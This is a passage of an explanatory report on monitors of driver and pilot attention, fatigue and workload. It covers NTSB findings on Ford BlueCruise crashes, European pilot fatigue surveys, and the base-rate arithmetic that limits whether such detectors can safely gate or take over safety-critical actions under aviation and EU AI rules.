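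The monitor's errors mattered more because the automation was unlikely to react. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, to avoid sudden braking for bridges and signs. Ford also told investigators that it would not expect that generation of emergency braking to respond in such conditions. The drivers were the only real protection against a stopped car. In both crashes, the driver ahead had just swerved around the stationary vehicle, which suggests that an attentive person could avoid it, although one of the two who swerved then lost control.

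The NTSB attributed the crashes mainly to the drivers' failure to respond and did not list the monitor among the probable causes. But it recommended that Ford change the monitor to add up short glances, distinguish the road from objects in front of it, and warn drivers in ways that take their eyes off the road for less time. It also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, to require the same of all new cars with partial automation. According to Collision Repair Mag, Ford responded that investigators had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise, and that the company would seriously consider the recommendations. The two positions are compatible, because a monitor can work as designed and still rate a distracted driver as attentive. NHTSA's own investigation was still open in spring 2026, according to ArcaMax.

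### How often do the cameras miss?

Two crashes can show how a monitor fails but not how often. To estimate its sensitivity, investigators would need a sample of inattentive drivers, including the many who did not crash. They would also need the number of hours driven in hands-free mode and recordings to check the camera's output against.

Such data hardly exist in the United States. The camera system saved only five seconds of data before each crash. In San Antonio, the main BlueCruise module recorded nothing about the crash. Ford learned of that crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB.

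The national figures are no better as a measure of risk, because they partly reflect how well each company detects crashes. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents involving partial automation, about 85% of the national total, while Ford reported 35. Tesla learned of most of its incidents through data sent by its cars, but Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed.

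It is also unclear how many crashes the monitors prevent. The NTSB considers Ford's combination of a camera and a steering sensor better than a steering sensor alone, which detects only that a person or object is turning the wheel. The board cites road studies in which drivers using partial automation looked away for longer and did more unrelated tasks than when driving manually. A gaze monitor may reduce this distraction without eliminating it. Researchers could test this by comparing similar drivers who use the same automation under different monitoring rules.

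### Sleepy pilots and the case for monitoring

Pilots also supervise automation for long periods, often at night. *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (Walsh, 2026) reports on a survey that about 7,200 pilots in 32 countries answered in August and early September 2026. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions and associations, commissioned the analysis from the consultancy Baines Simmons. Of the pilots surveyed, 76.8% said they had experienced at least one microsleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks.

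That description is too strong. Leff (2026), in *Study Says 77% Of Airline Pilots Fall Asleep In The Cockpit*, points out that the question combined microsleeps with head-nodding and fighting to keep one's eyes open, so the 76.8% would include pilots who struggled to stay awake but succeeded. Tired pilots may also have been more likely to respond, since participation was voluntary and the association promoting the survey campaigns for stronger protection against fatigue. An earlier survey of almost 6,900 pilots, described by TravelDailyNews, gave a similar figure of 75%, but this is weak confirmation if both surveys attracted the same kinds of pilots.

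Even with these limitations, the survey is evidence that sleepiness in the cockpit is a problem. Among pilots at low-cost airlines, 34.1% reported five or more such episodes in the period, compared with 19.6% at network airlines. Leff also describes a field study from 2020 that followed 392 aircrew at 24 airlines with sleep diaries, wrist monitors and sleepiness ratings. The estimated probability of high fatigue at the start of descent was 15% on daytime duties and 34% on night duties. The field study is better evidence of when fatigue occurs, because it followed crews through their duties instead of asking them to recall the events of a month.

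Neither result shows that a monitor would work in a cockpit. The survey counts pilots who had at least one episode, not episodes per flight hour, so it cannot show how often an alarm would be justified. A monitor designed for cars would also need changes. European rules allow pilots to take planned naps in their seats under set procedures, so closed eyes are not always an emergency. The system would have to identify which pilot was resting and detect whether the other was awake.

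A monitor could reveal fatigue that pilots do not report. In the survey, 24.2% of pilots said that when they were too fatigued to fly, they usually flew anyway and did not report it. Only 11.9% trusted their airline's fatigue reporting system. But pilots who fear punishment for reporting fatigue have the same reason to fear a camera that records it. As with the French air traffic controllers, acceptance would probably depend on who could see the data. The EU's rules for cars are one possible model. They require the drowsiness system to keep only the data it needs and to process them within a closed system.

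## From error rates to decisions: can a detector gate a safety-critical action?

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if the state it detects is rare. Serious overload is rare in most jobs, so accuracy alone is not enough to decide whether a machine should act on the detector's output.

### How many alarms are correct?

Suppose an operator is overloaded in 1% of working minutes, and a detector has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. This accuracy is better than most detectors have achieved when tested on new days or new people. The table shows the results over 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours.

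| True state | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overloaded | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not overloaded | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms are correct, so the positive predictive value is about 8%. The operator gets six false alarms an hour and one correct alarm roughly every two hours. The general formula, in which prevalence is the share of time the operator is overloaded, is:

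positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Raising sensitivity would hardly help. Even if the detector caught all 100 overloaded minutes, only 9% of its alarms would be correct, because most alarms come from the 9,900 normal minutes. For half the alarms to be correct at 90% sensitivity, false alarms would have to fall from 990 to 90, which requires a specificity of about 99.1%.

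Raising the alarm threshold until half the alarms are correct would reduce sensitivity from 90% to about 49%, if the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two states. For a less accurate detector, with the 71% sensitivity and specificity that researchers measured using dry electrodes in a light aircraft, only about 2% of alarms would be correct.

Fatigue can be much more common than overload. The field study of aircrew described in the previous section estimated a 34% probability of high fatigue at the start of descent on night duties. At that prevalence, 82% of the alarms from a detector with 90% sensitivity and specificity would be correct. But about one in 18 of its "normal" readings would come from a highly fatigued pilot, whereas in the first example about one in 900 came from an overloaded operator. As a state becomes more common, the same detector's alarms are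 more likely to be correct, but its "normal" readings become weaker evidence that an operator is fit.

People learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites hospital studies in which 85% to 99.4% of alarms were invalid and staff became measurably slower to respond to real ones. In the overload example, 92% of alarms are false, which is within that range.

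### Averaging over time

Averaging several readings before raising an alarm reduces random errors, but only to the extent that the errors are independent. If every pair of readings has an error correlation of r, the standard deviation of an average of n readings is √[(1 + (n − 1)r)/n] times that of a single reading. As n grows, this ratio approaches zero if the errors are independent (r = 0), but never falls below about 0.71 if r = 0.5.

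The next table applies this to one-minute readings from the detector in the overload example, with the threshold halfway between the normal and overloaded averages. Sensitivity equals specificity here if the overload lasts the whole window.

| Averaging window | Delay after sudden overload | Specificity, independent errors | Specificity, correlation 0.5 | Correct alarms, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
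| 1 minute | 0.5 minutes | 90% | 90% | 8% |
| 3 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 98.7% | 94.2% | 14% |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | over 99.9% | 95.8% | 19% |
| 30 minutes | 15 minutes | over 99.9% | 96.3% | 21% |

A ten-minute average would usually miss a four-minute overload because the delay is half the window, as with the 30-second windows described earlier. Raising the threshold makes better use of the longer window, since half of the ten-minute alarms could then be correct at 86% sensitivity, but the delay would increase to about seven minutes.

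The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, but real errors are certainly correlated. A badly placed electrode, a hot cockpit or an unusually fast resting pulse affects every reading in the same direction. In the extreme case, a detector with 90% specificity could give no false alarms for nine pilots and one every minute for the tenth, and averaging the tenth pilot's readings would not remove them.

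### Four kinds of gate

The table compares four kinds of gate by their more dangerous error and by the safest response when a sensor fails.

| Gate | More dangerous error | Safest response to sensor failure |
|---|---|---|
| Offering help | Usually neither, if the operator can decline | Base offers on task data and let the operator ask for help |
| Withholding an alert | False overload reading, which hides an alert the operator could have handled | Show every alert |
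| Blocking an automated action until the operator is fit | Missed unfitness, which starts the action without a capable supervisor | Do not start the action; if it is already running, bring it to a safe end |
| Taking control | False alarm, which removes control from a capable operator | Leave control with the operator |

When a detector is used only to offer help, a missed overload leaves the operator no worse off than without the system, and a false offer is usually just a nuisance. In Veyrié and colleagues' design, CODA, the air traffic control assistant described earlier, relies on traffic and task load alone when the mental-state estimate is missing or unreliable. It then cannot use its strongest mode, and if it loses the estimate while working, it also moves down a mode. Busy controllers talk and move more, which disturbs the sensors, so the assistant could reduce its help just when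 the controller needs it most.

Withholding alerts can do harm even when the detector is right, because an overloaded operator may still need the information. Conklin and colleagues propose a workload-based gate for cybersecurity alerts on submarines, where crews monitor them alongside other work. They point out that the busiest periods, such as a shallow passage through crowded waters, are also when a real intrusion would do the most damage. Their design therefore hides only low-value alerts under high load, and it shows more alerts when the submarine has external connections through which an attack could come. It also keeps every hidden alert for later audit and regularly makes the operator review some cases that the software would otherwise handle. These precautions are sensible, but nobody has tested whether they help crews catch more intrusions.

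Blocking an action until the operator is fit makes sense only if the operator has to supervise the action. For example, a car should not start steering itself while the driver is looking away. If the sensor fails before hands-free driving starts, the function can stay off. If it fails at speed, the car has to either stop on the motorway or return control to a driver who may not be ready, and an aircraft cannot stop at all. An emergency descent or collision-avoidance manoeuvre should never wait for a fit operator, because it is most needed when the operator is unfit.

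A detector that can take control from the pilot needs the lowest false-alarm rate of all, yet a sensor fault can look just like a real emergency. Rutten, Roelen and colleagues (2024), in *Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management*, a study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), note that a missing heartbeat clearly indicates incapacitation but that a disturbed signal can cause a false alert. The aircraft must not treat a healthy pilot as incapacitated because an electrode has come loose.

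### What aviation safety assessment tolerates

European certification rules for large aircraft require failures with worse consequences to be rarer. "Major" failures, which significantly reduce safety margins, must be "remote", "hazardous" ones "extremely remote", and "catastrophic" ones "extremely improbable". No single failure may cause a catastrophe. Rutten and colleagues considered cruise flight with one pilot at the controls while the other rests. They classed a failure to detect the first pilot's incapacitation as major, so its average probability should be no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour.

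If that limit applies to the combined event of a pilot becoming incapacitated and the detector missing it, the required sensitivity depends on how often pilots become incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues give a medical estimate of that rate and also surveyed European pilots, 6,300 of whom gave usable answers.

| Event | Rate per flight hour | Sensitivity needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, complete incapacitation at age 55–64 (upper estimate) | 1 in 1 million | None |
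| Taking over from a totally incapacitated colleague (survey) | 1 in 10,000 | 90% |
| Taking over from a subtly incapacitated colleague (survey) | 1 in 1,667 | 98.3% |
| Noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague (survey) | 1 in 435 | 99.6% |

The first row shows that sudden medical collapse is so rare that the calculated requirement could be met without a detector. Regulators are unlikely to accept this, since an undetected collapse with nobody else at the controls could be worse than "major". The other rows are uncertain because they rely on memory, and a few pilots reported extremely high numbers. The survey rate for total incapacitation is also about 200 times the 0.45 cases per million flight hours that the report cites from medical research. This is partly because pilots counted fatigue, which medical statistics leave out and which was the most common type of incapacitation or impairment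 they mentioned. The strictest requirement therefore applies to subtle impairment, which is also the hardest kind to detect.

False alarms are further from the target. If a mistaken takeover also counted as a major failure, the detector could make only one such error in about six million normal minutes. The detector in the overload example makes one in every ten, about 600,000 times the allowed rate. A takeover that the pilot could cancel instantly might count as less serious, but a modest change in classification would not close so large a gap.

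Proving that a detector meets the target would also take far more data than any study has collected. To be 95% confident that mistaken takeovers occur less than once in 100,000 hours, a developer would need about 300,000 hours of representative operation without a mistaken takeover. Only one of the classifiers described earlier ran live during a flight, and it made 120 test decisions there.

### The positions of European regulators

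Aircraft manufacturers have asked EASA to consider letting one pilot fly the cruise alone on long flights. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) conclude in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that nobody can currently demonstrate that this is as safe as flying with two pilots. They require a monitor to detect incapacitation as well as a second pilot would. In a 1971 simulation, colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice subtle incapacitation, averaging 90 seconds. A colleague can also see sweating or a change in skin colour, recognise an illogical action, and ask the pilot what is wrong.

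The final report considers existing monitors slower and less accurate than that. It also rules out EEG and ECG because pilots would not accept invasive sensors. Rutten and colleagues doubt that cameras can track eyelids reliably enough in all operating conditions. According to the 2024 report, a monitor set to avoid false warnings may not reliably raise an alarm until a pilot has been asleep, or dead, for several minutes.

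When one pilot flies alone while the other rests, each false alarm could wake the resting pilot. At six false alarms an hour, a 150-minute period alone at the controls would produce about 15. People can remain groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, so repeated false alarms would undermine the rest the arrangement is meant to provide. Some kind of monitoring is still needed, because in a simulator experiment for the same project, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone.

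The study did not test the manufacturers' own monitors because the manufacturers gave no details of how they work. It therefore concludes only that the case for safety is missing, and does not rule out an adequate monitor. EASA limits its conclusion to current cockpit designs and calls for better cockpit technology and more research. According to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*, the study also considered that a future "smart cockpit" with health monitoring might make new kinds of operation possible. Aviation doctors have raised similar objections. *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025), reprinted from an aerospace medicine journal, describes sensors and algorithms for detecting incapacitation as unavailable or not reliable enough.

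A machine-learning detector would also have to satisfy rules for AI. EASA has published guidance for "Level 1" systems, which enhance human abilities, and "Level 2" systems, which Veyrié and colleagues describe as working with people under human oversight. The most advanced Level 2 systems can reallocate tasks in real time, as a workload gate would. Veyrié and colleagues do not consider CODA a mature example. EASA later proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. The agency told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it would classify systems by their authority and set the required level of assurance according to their effect on safety. A detector that suggests help would then need less evidence than one that takes control, even if both used the same classifier. A second proposal will connect the general framework to existing aviation rules. *EASA Prepares for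 More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is moving towards requirements for specific areas of aviation.

The EU AI Act bans most emotion recognition at work, but not fatigue detection. *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system* excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from emotion recognition, including systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. The recital does not mention mental workload. A detector that also estimates stress, as CODA's does, is closer to the definition, although the ban has an exception for systems used for medical or safety reasons.

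A workload detector can be unreliable even if the ban on AI emotion recognition in the workplace doesn't cover it. Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025) quotes the lawmakers' objections to software that infers people's states of mind, including its "limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability". Workload detectors have the same weaknesses when a new person, a new task or a frightening situation changes the signals.

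### Triggers that need no physiology

Some automated systems take control in an emergency without estimating anyone's mental state. Automatic ground-collision avoidance, in service on F-16 and F-35 fighters, predicts the aircraft's path and pulls up if it is about to hit the ground. The correct action is the same whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on a target. The system waits until a capable pilot would almost certainly have acted, so the lack of a response is strong evidence that the pilot needs help.

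Several manufacturers also offer autopilots that start an emergency descent when cabin pressure falls, and Airbus has one that can follow a collision-avoidance instruction automatically. These triggers depend on physical quantities that engineers can measure and test against a known standard, but workload has no such standard.

Systems that respond to a dangerous situation, such as ground-collision avoidance systems, cannot replace every use of a workload detector, because they do not respond to the impairment that may lead to that situation. Large aircraft manoeuvre less sharply than fighters, so a ground-collision system must intervene earlier on them, when a capable pilot might still be about to act. The US Air Force has tested such systems for transports and bombers.

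Another approach is to monitor what the pilot does. Garmin's emergency autoland, available on some light aircraft, can divert to an airport and land when the pilot stops interacting with the controls and avionics. On some airliners, Boeing's crew alertness monitor displays a message when nobody has operated certain switches for a set time. But inactivity is weak evidence during cruise, when a healthy pilot may have nothing to do. Airbus developed a similar monitor, and a study of 28 flights concluded that pilot inputs alone were not enough to detect fatigue reliably. Eye measurements might have to supplement them.

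A system can directly test whether an operator is able to respond by requiring a response, as trains do with a dead man's switch that the driver must operate regularly. This test failed in the 2003 Waterfall rail accident in Australia, when an incapacitated driver's foot kept the switch's pedal pressed. Drivers can also learn to operate the switch almost automatically while barely alert.

Conklin and colleagues use equipment data to estimate the workload itself. Their submarine system would assume high load when, for example, the crew is tracking more than 15 nearby vessels or has made at least three manoeuvres in an hour. This avoids electrodes and calibration but, like the traffic data described earlier, doesn't account for fatigue. The thresholds are proposals, and they present the link between these data and human performance as an untested hypothesis.

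### The case for limited gating

A physiological gate is easiest to justify when it is combined with task data and restricted to low-risk actions. Suppose a controller is overloaded in 100 of 10,000 minutes, and 90 of those 100 fall in the 1,000 minutes when traffic is heavy. The controller is then overloaded in 9% of heavy-traffic minutes, compared with 1% of all minutes.

| Rule for offering help | Overloaded minutes detected (of 100) | False alarms | Correct alarms |
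|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| Heavy traffic alone | 90 | 910 | 9% |
| Both must agree | 81 | 91 | 47% |

Requiring the two sources to agree reduces false alarms from six an hour to about one every two hours, while detecting 81% of the overload. Neither source provides this benefit alone. However, the calculation assumes that the detector works equally well in heavy traffic, despite the effects of speech and stress. The rule also cannot help a controller who is overloaded or falling asleep in light traffic.

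Calibrating the detector to each pilot should make its estimate more accurate. For heart rate, Rutten and colleagues describe recording the pilot at rest for about five minutes before the flight. This corrects only the baseline, so the detector would also need labelled recordings of the pilot at work, for example from simulator training.

The detector should also be able to abstain. In *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2026) estimate a driver's workload, trust and perceived risk as a range of possible values instead of a single number. A gate could act only if the whole range lay above its threshold, and abstain if the range crossed it. They fitted a separate model to each of 20 people in a driving simulator, using occasional self-ratings and records of when each person used the automation. For most participants, the estimates reached at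 least 75% consistency with the test data. The true value could therefore still fall outside the range fairly often, and the gate could act on a wrong estimate. The method has also not yet been shown to work with physiological signals.

The remaining condition is that a mistaken action does no harm. Veyrié and colleagues keep CODA away from tasks that separate aircraft. They also require that each task it helps with has limited consequences and that the controller can see, interrupt and reverse it. Preparing a routine change to an aircraft's radar identification code can qualify. A speed change can qualify if it only smooths the flow of traffic, but not if it keeps two aircraft apart. The software therefore needs the controller's reason for the speed change, which may not be obvious from the instruction itself.

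Even with these safeguards, the gate would not be reliable enough to take control. Suppose the system first prompted the operator and took over only if there was no response, and that fit operators missed 1% of prompts. The 91 false alarms in the table would still cause about one mistaken takeover every 180 hours, roughly 550 times the rate for a major failure. An overloaded operator might also be able to respond, so the prompt would test for incapacity rather than overload.

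A low-risk gate can become riskier as an organisation relies on it more. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) describes how a mode that reallocates tasks under high workload can become the accepted standard for how people should work. If managers give each controller more aircraft because they expect the assistant to step in, a missed overload leaves the controller with more traffic than before and no extra help.
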